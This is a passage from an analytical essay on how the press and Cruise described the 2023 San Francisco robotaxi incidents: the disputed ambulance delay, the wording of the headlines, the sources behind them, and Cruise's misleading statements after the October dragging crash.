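California has since written more specific standards. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an electronic order from local officials. The police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, although the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's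 April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that it carries no set penalty. It would be unfair to judge Cruise's conduct in 2023 by these later rules, but they give some idea of what the state came to consider reasonable, and a car that stands in front of an ambulance for six minutes falls well short of that.

The new rules also require reports that would have helped with this case. When a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, the company must state how many minutes it was stopped and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. But the requirement covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, in person or remotely. Cruise said it "was able to navigate" its car away after the ambulance left. If staff only advised the software, the company might not have to report a similar stop today.

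There is a reasonable case that Cruise's car handled the scene badly and a weaker case that it broke the law. Blame for the death would also require the car to have caused harm, and the evidence shows at most a small added risk.

### Why the bus does not clear Cruise

Some of those who corrected the story made the opposite mistake. Gizmodo and Friedman both read the city's statement as clearing Cruise. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems, went further. According to the editors' note in its entry *Incident 563*, city officials had said that the robotaxi's delay "did not contribute to the fatal outcome". None of the published passages of the city's statement contains that claim.

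The fact that a bus struck Davis does not show that the robotaxis did no harm, because a death can have more than one but-for cause. The bus was certainly one, since without the collision there would have been no patient. That leaves open whether a faster ambulance could have saved him. Ambulance patients are already hurt or ill, so if the original injury cleared everyone who came later, nobody could ever be blamed for blocking an ambulance. The news about the bus did show that neither a Cruise car nor a human-driven car had hit Davis, but it had no bearing on the length of the delay or its medical effect.

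It is also a mistake to read "has not attributed" as "has ruled out". The city's statement would be true whether the fire chief had examined the crew's claim and rejected it or had taken no position on it. Officials who had ruled the delay out could have said so, and presumably would have had to explain how they knew.

A better argument for Cruise, which does not depend on the bus, is that the delay was short, the injuries were severe, and research suggests that a delay of a minute or so rarely changes the outcome. Understanding AI concluded roughly that the delay was very unlikely to have made the difference, adding that nobody will ever know for sure. The available evidence supports that conclusion, which is weaker than saying Cruise was "cleared".

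### A longer delay, or a human driver

Changing one fact at a time shows what each claim depends on. Suppose first that the Cruise car had held the ambulance for ten minutes after the crew had loaded Davis. The delay would be hard to dispute, because no crew needs that long to secure a patient who is already on board. The possible contribution to his death would also be more serious, since the estimates in the table put the added risk at between one and a little over three percentage points. But-for cause would still be unproven, because on those figures only about 2% to 6% of the deaths that followed such a delay would be due to it. Going further would require Davis's medical records. If they showed, for example, that his blood pressure had collapsed during the wait from an injury that surgeons can usually repair, the general statistics would no longer be the best guide.

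The judgement of Cruise's conduct would change most. A company might be forgiven for needing a minute to understand what its car was doing in a confusing scene, but it would have no excuse after ten minutes with responders asking for help through the car's window.

Suppose a person had been driving the car and had stopped in the same place for the same length of time. The obstruction, the delay and the added risk would be the same, since none of them depends on who or what was driving. Only the question of blame would change. The physicians interviewed by Understanding AI said that human drivers commonly get in the way of ambulances. But most drivers respond to a shout or a wave. A driver who sat still for six minutes while an ambulance waited behind would need a good explanation, and "I was yielding" would be a weak one unless an officer had told the driver to stay.

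A fine and a point on the licence would deal with that one driver, but Cruise's cars shared their software, so a mistake by one was likely to recur in the others until the company corrected it. By 14 August the city had complained to Cruise and its regulators about dozens of similar episodes. If Cruise deserves blame for its conduct that night, much of it is for failing to fix these problems beforehand.

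## How the headlines were worded

The OECD page on the ambulance case lists the outlet and headline of 58 news items dated 30 August to 15 September 2023. This small set shows which of the six claims the headlines conveyed, from the cars being present to the cars being to blame.

Software compiled the list, and its quality is uneven. Three entries have "20", "Read more" and "10 septiembre, 2023" in place of a headline. Others are about Cruise's plans for Seattle or a protest at its offices. A listed headline may also differ from the one readers saw. For example, a TechSpot (2023) headline appears cut short in one entry and in full in the next. The list also omits SFGate's article, whose reporter had read the crew's reports closely. It therefore shows what kinds of wording were used, but not how common each was in the coverage as a whole.

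Seventeen entries have headlines that don't mention the dispute over the ambulance, and four more appeared after the city identified the bus. Excluding these leaves 37 entries, some with duplicate headlines. Scripps News' *Person dies after 2 driverless cars block ambulance on way to hospital* also ran on three local television stations' sites, The Straits Times reprinted a headline from The New York Times, and TechSpot's headline appears twice. Counting each wording once gives 32 headlines.

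The table sorts the headlines into three groups. The first contains headlines that name a source, which means they mention the fire department, its staff or city officials. The second contains headlines that name no source but mark the obstruction as a claim, with a word such as "claim", "allegedly", "accused" or "denies". The table counts all other headlines as stating the obstruction as fact.

| What the headline does | Number out of 32 |
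|---|---|
| Names a source for the accusation | 14 |
| Marks the accusation as a claim without naming a source | 9 |
| States the obstruction as fact | 9 |
| Links the cars to the death in causal words ("contributed", "led to", "because") | 6 |
| Links them by putting the two events side by side ("dies after", "and the patient died") | 11 |
| Mentions only that the crash or incident was fatal | 7 |
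| Does not mention the death | 8 |
| Includes Cruise's denial | 8 |
| Indicates what struck the man | 1 |

The first three rows add up to 32, and so do the next four. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, one headline said that Cruise's cars "hindered life-saving efforts", which hints at a death but doesn't mention one.

Most of the 32 headlines presented the obstruction as somebody's claim. But 17 linked the cars to the death, and seven of those stated the obstruction as fact. No headline mentioned the police car that was also in the way or how long the ambulance waited. Only the Daily Mail indicated what had hit the man, calling him a "car crash victim", which turned out to be wrong.

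The headlines became less careful over time. None of the 12 dated before 4 September stated the obstruction as fact, but nine of the 20 from that date onwards did. By then several newsrooms had watched Cruise's video and reported the company's side, so later writers had more information available. They probably did worse because many were rewriting other outlets' stories and had not seen the crew's reports or spoken to Cruise.

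### How wording suggests a cause

Seven headlines, one of them in French, said that a person died "after" the cars blocked the ambulance. Most readers will assume that the blockage caused the death. An editor could have used the same crew report to write "Person dies after police car blocks ambulance", and readers would have blamed the police.

The line under the Scripps News headline said that authorities "allege" the delay was "partly to blame", but the headline left out both qualifications. Its closing words, "on way to hospital", also misleadingly suggest that the cars stopped an ambulance already on the road. The crew wrote that they could not leave the scene.

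The word "and" can have the same effect. In Popular Science's headline, the taxis "blocked an ambulance and the patient died, San Francisco fire department says". The attribution covers both events, but nobody disputed that the patient had died. The dispute was over whether the cars had obstructed the ambulance and whether that had affected the patient, and the headline only implies the second point, through "and". The article's first sentence is more cautious, with the wording "potentially contributing to the patient's death". The Times of India used a comma and the words "patient later dies", where "later" at least shows that some time passed between the two events.

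Some headlines qualified only part of what they implied. SiliconANGLE wrote "Patient dies after Cruise vehicles allegedly block ambulance in San Francisco". "Allegedly" applies to the blocking but not to "dies after", so a careful reader may doubt that the cars were in the way and still assume that, if they were, the patient died because of it. SFist's headline of 1 September opened with what the fire department "Now Says" and closed with "Contributing to Victim's Death", which could be part of the department's claim or SFist's own conclusion. In France, Tom's Guide used the conditional tense, a press convention for unconfirmed reports, to say that firefighters had been slowed down. The same headline described the robotaxis as "accused of a man's death", which is more than the crew had alleged.

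Attribution can also disappear when one outlet rewrites another's story. On 3 September the San Francisco Standard's headline was "SF Fire Dept.: Person Dies After Robotaxi Blocked Ambulance". Three days later the website Next Big Future published "Person Dies After Cruise Robotaxi Blocked San Francisco Ambulance", which repeats all six words after the Standard's colon in the same order but omits the fire department. The resemblance doesn't prove copying, since short headlines about the same event are often alike. But an accusation that the Standard attributed to the department became a plain statement of fact. The attribution could have been kept, as it was by the French site Developpez.com, which published almost the same sentence in translation with the words "according to San Francisco's firefighters".

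Three Spanish-language headlines, all dated 8 September, differed in how strongly they linked the blocked ambulance to the patient's death. El Tiempo put a colon between the blocked ambulance and "paciente murió" (patient died). El Universal joined the two events with "y" (and). A third outlet, Tiempo, wrote "Paciente murió porque taxis autónomos bloquearon ambulancia" (patient died because autonomous taxis blocked ambulance). "Because" implies that the patient would not have died if the cars had not blocked the ambulance, which neither the paramedic nor the fire chief had claimed in any published remark.

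Twenty-one of the 32 headlines used the verb "block" or its French or Spanish equivalent, which can mean either that a car stood in the way or that nothing could get past. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people rated how misleading Chinese headlines about 30 real events were. On a five-point scale, they rated headlines an average of 0.76 points more misleading when a negative verb replaced a neutral one. The sample was small and the study did not test "blocked", but the result suggests that readers can notice a loaded verb.

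The choice of verb can also favour the company. Two television stations, KRON4 and WKRN, ran headlines saying that Cruise "refutes" the accusation. Many people use "refute" to mean "deny", but it strictly means "disprove", and Cruise had not disproved the accusation. Both headlines also overstated the accusation by describing it as a claim that the blocked ambulance "led to victim's death".

### The New York Times headline and its article

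The New York Times had better evidence than most outlets, but its headline draws only on the article's first three paragraphs. Those set out the fire department's report, including the police vehicle that had to move. The fourth and fifth paragraphs describe Cruise's footage, including the traffic that got past the remaining car and the figure of about 90 seconds.

The longer version of the headline, "Blocked Ambulance Response to Fatal Accident", doesn't imply that the taxis were involved in the accident, but it has a different flaw because it suggests that the ambulance had trouble reaching the victim. The fire chief's comment, about halfway through the article, also suggests this, but according to the article, the department's report is about an ambulance trying to leave.

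*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) judges whether a headline is misleading by comparing what a reader would understand from the headline and its picture with what the same reader would understand from the whole article. The headline is misleading if the article overturns the reader's view of what happened, why, who was responsible or how serious it was, but not if the article only adds detail.

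By that test, the New York Times headline is a borderline case. Someone who read the article would still believe that the fire department had accused Cruise. But a reader who had pictured a trapped ambulance would learn that it got past the car in about a minute and a half, and would probably take the obstruction less seriously. The headline attributed the accusation accurately and matched the article's opening; its fault was leaving out how soon the ambulance got past. Few readers would have discovered this omission on social media, where people share more than three quarters of links without opening them, according to research that Li and colleagues cite.

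### Headlines that did better

The first story, published by Forbes on 31 August, had one of the best headlines: "Firefighters Say Cruise Robotaxi Delayed Ambulance After Deadly Accident, But The Company Denies It". It names the source of the claim and includes the company's denial. "Delayed" implies that the ambulance did eventually leave, and "After" places the accident before the alleged delay, so the headline attributes the death to the accident and not to the cars. Its main flaw is that "Firefighters" is a loose word for an ambulance crew.

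Silicon Republic did something similar in ten words: "US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal accident". The headline's weak point is "US reports", which most readers would take to mean news reports. The Guardian named San Francisco officials as the source, put "delayed patient care" in quotation marks and left out the death. Omitting the death kept readers from inferring that the delay caused it, but also hid why the story mattered.

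Seven headlines led with the company's response. CNBC's said that Cruise "disputes claim" of a delay, and TechSpot's fuller headline said that Cruise "denies its self-driving taxis hindered ambulance response in fatal pedestrian accident". These headlines made clear that the facts were in dispute, but some left out important details. CNBC's omitted both the death and the accuser, so a reader could not tell whether the claim came from a paramedic or a passing motorist. NBC Bay Area's said that Cruise "pushes back against claims from the SF fire department" without saying what the claims were. SFist's second headline, on 3 September, named both sides, but its article still misreported the fire department as alleging that the ambulance could not respond to the scene.

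### Do people agree on which headlines mislead?

Rony, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models*, had three people compare 60 headlines with their articles, which covered health, business, and science and technology. All three called 18 headlines misleading and 23 acceptable, and they disagreed on the other 19. The researchers counted a headline as misleading if at least one of the three thought so, which gave a total of 37. A majority vote would have given 27.

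The researchers also tested language models. GPT-4 agreed with the three people on 37 of the 41 unanimous cases but called only five of the 19 split cases misleading. Those scores are mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. The disagreement among the people is more useful here because a better model cannot remove it. If three attentive people who have read the article often disagree, an editor cannot expect to satisfy every reader.

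Most people who knew the evidence would probably find Tiempo's "because" misleading, since nobody had shown the causal link it asserts. Sensible people might disagree about the Standard's headline, which used "dies after" with an attribution. Some would say the Standard merely reported a connection the department had made, while others would say the headline makes that connection look stronger than "no matter how minimal" allows.

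### What codes and crash guidelines ask for

Journalists' codes of ethics cover headlines, though not in much detail. Under the British Editors' Code (2026), the press must not publish misleading information, "including headlines not supported by the text", and must correct significant errors promptly and prominently. An editor who drops an attribution that the article contains would break the first rule. Scripps News did this when its headline stated as fact what its article said authorities "allege", although the code does not cover Scripps, an American outlet. The New York Times headline would probably not break the rule, because the article supports what the headline does say.

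The Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics*, a voluntary American standard, comes closer to addressing omission. It calls for special care not to "misrepresent or oversimplify" when previewing or summarising a story, and states that "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". An older version, posted as the Chicago Headline Club's *Journalist's Code of Ethics*, specifically warned against using headlines to "highlight incidents out of context".

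Britain's Road Collision Reporting Guidelines offer more practical advice. Transport journalist Laura Laker wrote them with the University of Westminster's Active Travel Academy, as Press Gazette reported at their launch. Under the first guideline, reporters should say what they know and what they don't, and update stories as facts emerge. *What does the research tell us?* (2021) justifies this on the grounds that readers will otherwise fill in the gaps themselves. It also quotes the British press regulator's instruction to "distinguish between claims and facts" when reporting major incidents.

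Following the first guideline would have prevented an error in San Francisco. Reporters wrote that a car had hit the man, when they could have written that the authorities had not yet said what hit him.

The second guideline is to avoid the word "accident" until the facts are known, because it suggests that nobody could have prevented the event. Five of the 32 headlines used it. Press Gazette reported that some editors told the guidelines' developers the word is not always a problem. In this case, it did much less harm than "dies after".

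Under the third guideline, reporters should mention the driver and not just the vehicle. "A car hit a woman" leaves out the person at the wheel. The guideline wasn't written for driverless cars, but the same reasoning applies because a company designed the robotaxi and supervises it. "Cruise robotaxi" is therefore better for readers than "driverless taxi", which leaves out the company and makes one firm's conduct look like a feature of the technology.

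Some of the problems with wording start before a story reaches a newsroom. In *Journalist, Laura Laker, seeks support*, Laker wrote that hurried journalists often copy the wording of the emergency services. In San Francisco, "blocked" and "contributed" both came from the crew's reports. Road Collision Reporting Guidelines' *Use in blue light communications* gives British police and fire services templates for statements about a crash. Besides the time and place, the police template has room for local casualty figures, and the fire service template has room for safety advice to drivers. But a template for press releases would not have helped here, because Forbes used a records request to obtain an internal complaint, which the paramedic had no duty to write with headlines in mind.

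### The headlines the evidence allowed

On 31 August reporters had the crew's accusation and Cruise's denial. A fair headline would have been:

> Ambulance crew says robotaxis delayed it at fatal crash; Cruise denies this

"Ambulance crew" is more exact than "officials" or "fire department", and shows that the source was close to the events but did not speak for the city. "Says" is neutral, whereas "claims" suggests disbelief and "reveals" implies that the accusation is true. "Robotaxis" is plural because the reports mentioned two. "Delayed" is what the crew complained of, and unlike "blocked" it cannot mean that the ambulance never got out. "At fatal crash" mentions the death but links it to the collision. "Cruise denies this" gives the company's position and identifies whose cars they were.

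The subheading should give the facts that don't fit in the headline: nobody had accused the robotaxis of hitting the man, and it was not yet clear what had hit him or whether the delay had affected his chances of survival.

An editor could reasonably want the crew's most serious allegation in the headline as well, and "Robotaxi delay contributed to patient's death, ambulance crew says" would report it fairly. But "contributed" is ambiguous, so it fits better in the article, where there is room to quote the paramedic's "no matter how minimal".

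By 2 September reporters had seen the video, which put a limit on the delay:

> Crew says robotaxis delayed ambulance at fatal crash; Cruise video suggests under 90 seconds

The headline now gives evidence instead of the denial, which is more useful to readers and less flattering to Cruise, since the company had said that the ambulance left "immediately". "Cruise video" makes clear who owned the footage. The headline uses "suggests", which is weaker than "shows", because the public could not check the video and the footage does not settle whether responders lost time earlier. It includes "under 90 seconds" because readers need to know the length of the delay to judge the accusation. The first paragraph should explain that this period starts when the crew had loaded the patient.

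On 13 September, the day after the city's statement, the new fact was the bus:

> City bus hit pedestrian who died, San Francisco says; robotaxi delay still disputed

"City bus" corrects the earlier reports of a car and shows that the city, which had been criticising Cruise, operated the vehicle that hit the man. The attribution to San Francisco matters because the city was describing a collision involving its own bus. "Still disputed" keeps readers from concluding that the bus's involvement settles the argument about the ambulance. Under a strict reading of the British guidelines, "city bus driver" would be better, though it is one word longer.

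The headline leaves out that the man was crossing away from a junction. In Streetsblog California's *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims*, four transport researchers advise journalists to check for a nearby crosswalk before mentioning such a detail, and note that crossing elsewhere is legal in many places. A headline has no room for that explanation, and without it the detail would encourage readers to blame the dead man.

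### The editor's objections

The corpus offers little evidence that qualified headlines are too long. The proposed headline for 31 August has 12 words, as many as the one from Scripps News. Forbes included both the accusation and the denial in 14 words, as many as Popular Science used without the denial.

Li and colleagues tested the point on a larger scale by having a language model rewrite 500 misleading headlines, each with its picture, using at most three extra words. The model fixed 78% of them when it had no other constraint, and 54% when it also had to keep as much of the original wording and style as possible. Other models judged whether the rewrites had worked, and people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with them 95% of the time. About two thirds of the original headlines were misleading because they lacked background or a condition, which a few words can often supply. The researchers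 had already discarded cases on which their two labelling models disagreed, so borderline headlines may be harder to fix. Rewriting worked much less well when the picture caused the false impression.

Adding "fire department says" to the Scripps News headline would have restored the attribution, but "dies after" would still have suggested a cause. Fixing that would have meant rewriting the headline, though the new version would not have needed more space.

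Long headlines are a greater problem when a phone or website cuts off the end. The OECD page cut the words "in fatal pedestrian accident" from TechSpot's headline. The New York Times, KRON4, the Guardian and Popular Science all put the source of the accusation last, so a similar cut would have made the accusation read as fact. Forbes and the Standard put the source first. Moving the source forward adds no words, and if a cut removes the denial, readers can still see that someone is making an accusation.

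The editor also objects, rightly, that an official accusation is news in itself. An ambulance crew had complained in writing that two robotaxis delayed a dying patient, days after the state let the company expand. Waiting for proof would have kept that from the public for weeks, and perhaps permanently, since some of the relevant records are still not public. But this argument only justifies headlines that present the accusation as an accusation, not the nine that stated the obstruction as fact or those that exaggerated the crew's charge. Deadline pressure doesn't excuse most of these headlines either, since Forbes had published a better one at least four days earlier.

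## Fire department reports and company video as sources

Several headlines about the ambulance attributed the accusation to the San Francisco Fire Department. This was accurate in that the accusation came from department paperwork, but a paramedic had written it, and the department's leaders had not said they agreed.

### How a paramedic became "the fire department"

Forbes got the paramedic's report through a records request. Gizmodo at first described the document as leaked and then corrected itself, and Friedman also called it "the leaked report". A leak would suggest that somebody wanted the story published. Someone could still have told Forbes what to request, but a city doesn't vouch for what its staff wrote by answering a records request.

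As other outlets took up the story, they attributed one employee's complaint to firefighters, department officials or the department itself, which made it read like an official finding. Forbes's headline had "Firefighters Say", and The New York Times had "San Francisco Fire Dept. Says". Popular Science put "San Francisco Fire Department officials claim" under its photograph, and KTVU wrote that "the fire department stated" that the cars had blocked the ambulance.

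The New York Times wrote that the department "confirmed the report". An organisation that confirms a document vouches that a member of its staff wrote it, whereas endorsing the document means vouching for its contents, ideally after checking them.

After a crash in October 2023, one Cruise employee texted another that their "leaders have failed us". The text is genuine, since it appears in a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. But the headline "Our leaders have failed us, Cruise says" would be misleading, because one employee's text is not the company's position.

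The paramedic's report is less clear-cut. Staff wrote such reports as part of their work, and the city cited them to regulators as evidence against the robotaxi companies, so reporters had some reason to think the department stood by this one. They could have checked by asking whether the department agreed that the delay contributed to the death, and reported any refusal to answer.

### The fire chief's comments

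Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson did little to discourage the stronger reading. "I have yet to see Cruise taking responsibility for anything," she told The New York Times in its article about the case. Friedman quotes her as telling Forbes that "all a car has to do is stop somewhere and we're screwed". She also repeated her warning that seconds matter.

None of these remarks attributes Sammy Davis's death to Cruise. But the fire chief invited readers to make that connection by stressing the danger of delays in response to a story about a death, and she never cautioned in her published comments that she might not share the paramedic's conclusion.

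On 12 September, the city denied that Nicholson had attributed the death to Cruise and faulted the press for suggesting she had. But the headlines in The New York Times, Popular Science and KTVU had named her department, not her, so the denial didn't address what most readers had seen. It also came 12 days after the Forbes story, although Nicholson could have said what she believed on the first day. Reporters were wrong to present the paramedic's view as the department's, and the department should have corrected them sooner.

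### The city's dispute with Cruise

The department also had an interest in the dispute. On 16 August, two days after Davis died, San Francisco (2023) asked the CPUC to suspend Cruise's expansion while the city prepared a formal challenge. To get a suspension, the city had to argue that it would otherwise suffer serious harm, that its challenge was likely to succeed, and that the expansion would harm the public more than a delay would harm Cruise.

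The city argued that the CPUC had acknowledged the hazards to emergency crews but set no conditions to address them, and had skipped the environmental review that California law requires. As evidence of harm, the motion described a Cruise car that intruded on a firefighting scene in July and took 30 minutes to direct away, and two incidents in which Cruise cars had run over fire hoses. It also cited a forecast by Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, that the fleet of 390 cars would grow to "several times this scale" within six months. The city said a suspension would do Cruise little harm because the company could keep running its existing service.

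The fire department did not sign the motion, but its deputy chief of operations, Darius Luttropp, supported it with a written declaration. The San Francisco City Attorney's press release, *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023), quotes Nicholson as saying that the companies had no incentive to "solve their problems". So the department was already helping one side in a legal dispute two weeks before the Forbes story. The New York Times reported that the city opposed the expansion, but only in the second half of its article.

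The SFMTA was in an even more awkward position because it was one of the three agencies behind the motion and also ran the bus that hit Davis. It had reason to want Cruise blamed and the bus's role played down. Its announcement that a Muni bus had struck him went against both interests, which makes it easier to believe. But its claim that the driver had noticed nothing suited the agency, and no passenger appears to have confirmed it publicly.

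Each side also described other incidents in ways that suited its interests. On 17 August a Cruise car and a fire truck crashed at an intersection. In its September application, San Francisco wrote that the car had "failed to yield" and collided with the truck. Cruise, quoted by SFist (2023), said its car had entered on a green light and "was struck by an emergency vehicle". Both accounts could be true, since a driver with a green light must still give way to a siren. But if a reporter used only one, the choice would have affected whom readers blamed.

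### The charge of deliberate distortion

In the online publication Pirate Wires, Friedman went well beyond accusing the city of bias. She wrote of "a sprawling web of disinformation" and said that someone in the fire department had lied. She suggested "a concerted, union-driven effort to delay the roll-out of AV" as a possible motive.

Friedman's suspicion has some support. The city and some unions did want to stop the expansion. The paramedic's account partly conflicts with Cruise's footage and ends with a general complaint about the company, so it is not a neutral record. But Friedman introduces the union theory with "maybe", names no union official, and cites no message or instruction to anyone.

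Other evidence counts against a plot. The paramedic's report went to the deputy chief of operations, the post held by the city's witness, the day before the city filed its motion. The city did not mention the ambulance in the motion's argument. One day may have been too little time to add it, but the city had almost four more weeks before its September application and left the case out of that too. Officials who had invented a death to stop the robotaxis would presumably have used it. A crew trying to frame Cruise would also have had little reason to record that a police car was in the way too.

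The dates don't fit Friedman's claim that press coverage of the death led to a partial pause in the expansion. The pause was the DMV's request that Cruise halve its fleet, which she herself dates to 18 August. That was the day after the crash with the fire truck and 13 days before Forbes published anything about the ambulance.

The paramedic is more likely to have been sincere but biased than to have lied. Someone whose colleagues had complained about robotaxis for months might easily assume that a stationary one was stuck and that the wait had mattered, which is a good reason to check the account.

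Friedman gave journalists good advice, to "be skeptical of your sources", but she had treated Cruise's video as conclusive. Less than three weeks later, Cruise used another video to give reporters a false picture of a much worse incident.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light when she paused in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her.

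The Cruise car stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it began a routine manoeuvre to pull out of traffic. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet before it detected interference with a tyre and stopped. Its programming would otherwise have allowed it to continue for up to 100 feet or a full block, looking for a safe place to stop. The woman survived. Fortune (2024) called the incident the most serious in Cruise's history. The police considered the Nissan driver "most at fault" and also cited the woman.

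The Nissan driver caused the first collision, and Cruise's software caused the dragging. For several days, most of the public heard about only one of these events at a time.

The fire department's news release described a woman "pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle" and didn't mention the Nissan. The description was true, and the rescuers may not have known about the Nissan, which had left before they arrived. But the first news stories blamed the robotaxi alone. One Cruise executive wrote to another that night, "we are drowning", and the company later counted 165 pieces of coverage, its biggest spike for any incident.

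### What Cruise told reporters

These stories were wrong, as Cruise said. Within minutes of the crash, the company had a 14-second video from its car that showed the Nissan hitting the woman. Most of what is known about what Cruise did next comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors.

| Time on 3 October | What happened inside Cruise | What Cruise told the press |
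|---|---|---|
| 12:16 a.m. | Press staff, unaware of the dragging, draft notes for reporters. | The notes include the line that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. |
| 12:53 a.m. | Vogt and the communications team have worked on a public statement. | The statement does not mention the dragging. |
| 3:45 a.m. | A director tells a chat channel of 77 staff that the car drove on, apparently with the woman under it. | No change |
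| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide against amending the statement. | No change |
| Until well into the afternoon | Engineers confirm the dragging in detail. | Staff keep giving out the "complete stop" line and showing a video that ends at or just before the robotaxi's impact. |

The video that reporters saw lasted 21 seconds, because Cruise had slowed down the 14-second original. Staff showed it to outlets such as CBS News, SFGate and KRON4 by sharing a screen, so the reporters had no copy to study. By 6:30 that morning, the company also had a 45-second version, taken from nine cameras, that showed the dragging, but it withheld this version from the press.

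Vogt reportedly wanted to spare viewers the sight of the woman's injuries. That is a decent reason not to show the dragging, but it doesn't explain why nobody described it or why staff kept saying the car had stopped.

One interviewee told Quinn Emanuel that the leaders feared losing credibility if they edited a statement they had already agreed on. They also wanted to avoid another round of news coverage. Cruise's head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press", but Cruise had given reporters a false statement and repeated it after its leaders had learned what happened. The line stayed in Cruise's notes until 13 October, when a company lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

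Cruise's wish to correct the press helps explain how this happened. On the night of the crash, its leaders were preoccupied with proving who had hit the woman first. The dragging was essential to understanding how she had been hurt, but it had no bearing on who hit her first, so it seemed to them like a distraction from the correction.

CNBC reported as fact that the Cruise car "immediately came to a stop". ABC News attributed the claim to Cruise, which was better practice but still gave its readers false information.

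The headlines were now wrong in the other direction. ABC News's *Woman gets pinned under driverless car after being hit by other vehicle* (Deliso, 2023) did not mention the dragging. The local station KGO's version was *Woman injured after being struck by SF hit-and-run driver* (Howland, Johns and Phan, 2023), and its full headline added "trapped under autonomous car, Cruise says". Both headlines mention the robotaxi, but "pinned" and "trapped" suggest that the car was simply in the way, so readers would have put all the blame on the Nissan driver. The reporters could not have known about the dragging from what Cruise had shown them, so most of the fault lies with the company.

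### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise was somewhat more open with its regulators than with the press, but still not forthcoming. On 3 October its staff met the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, intending to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging aloud. The presenter's internet connection kept failing, so the officials probably did not see the whole video clearly. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it, but nobody did.

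NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency. The rules required a description of what happened after a crash. In the second report, filed on 10 October, Cruise said there were "no updates". It included the dragging in the third, after consulting General Motors.

When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, it accused the company of showing it only part of the video and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's staff maintained they had played the full version. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had played it or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV had seen.

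Within weeks Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut almost a quarter of its workforce, according to *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). In January 2024 Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations.

In *City Attorney applauds DMV decision*, the San Francisco City Attorney again called for the CPUC to reverse the expansion. Hope (2024) reported in *San Francisco Files Lawsuit to Slow Self-Driving Taxi Rollout* that the city later sued the commission.

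Quinn Emanuel's findings need the same scrutiny as the paramedic's. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The firm found that the evidence "to date" did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. That finding does not cover the press, whom Cruise's leaders admitted they never told about the dragging.

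Still, much of the report is damaging to the clients who paid for it, which makes those parts more credible. Cruise also said publicly that it accepted the conclusions, so a journalist could fairly attribute them to the company, whereas nobody could fairly attribute the paramedic's conclusion to the fire department.

### What a reporter can check

A reporter who is offered a video should ask where the full recording begins and ends, which cameras it comes from, and who chose the cut. In October, the answers would have shown that the clip stopped at the most important moment. The August footage was less suspicious because it ran much longer and included details that didn't help Cruise, but the company also set the conditions under which reporters watched it.

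Other evidence can sometimes show what a company's video leaves out. On the morning after the October crash, a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that outsiders could work out that the woman had been dragged by comparing Cruise's video of the moments before the impact with a bystander's video of where the car ended up. Reporters who had seen Cruise's video could have made roughly that comparison the same day.

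Timestamps are useful for statements as well as for video. Cruise's press staff wrote the "complete stop" line before the company had downloaded the car's full recording. A reporter who received the line at noon could have asked when it was written and whether anyone had since checked it against the data.

Ambulance dispatch logs normally record when a crew arrives at the scene, leaves for the hospital and gets there. A reporter could use a log from 14 August to check Cruise's claim that the ambulance left "immediately", especially by comparing it with the time in the video when the crew finished loading Davis. The log would not show when the crew was ready to drive off, so the reporter would still have to ask them.

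A second witness is most valuable if they saw the event from a different position and have a different employer. In August, the police officer who spoke to Cruise through the car, or the driver of the other ambulance that got past, could have added more than a second report from the same crew. Even an investigation with Quinn Emanuel's access can miss valuable witnesses. According to notes from an earlier internal review, one remote assistance worker had seen and heard the October impact and another had seen the car already pulling over, but one declined to speak to the law firm and the other did not respond.

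A source with an interest in the outcome can still be right. Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, had campaigned against the robotaxi expansion. On 4 October he told a Forbes reporter that the Cruise car had dragged the woman at least 20 feet. The reporter asked Cruise how this fit with its statement that the car had come to a "complete stop", and asked to see the video. Cruise declined to address the question and said it was no longer sharing the footage. On 6 October Forbes published the claim under the headline "Cruise Robotaxi Dragged Woman 20 Feet In Recent Accident, Local Politician Says", which attributed it to one politician rather than to "the city". The full video confirmed Peskin's claim.

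## What remains after a correction

On 12 September 2023, San Francisco announced that a city bus had hit Sammy Davis. The news could change what people believed about the robotaxis only if those who had seen the earlier headlines came across it, accepted it and remembered it. Research suggests that many people would have dropped out at each step.

### Misleading headlines on accurate articles

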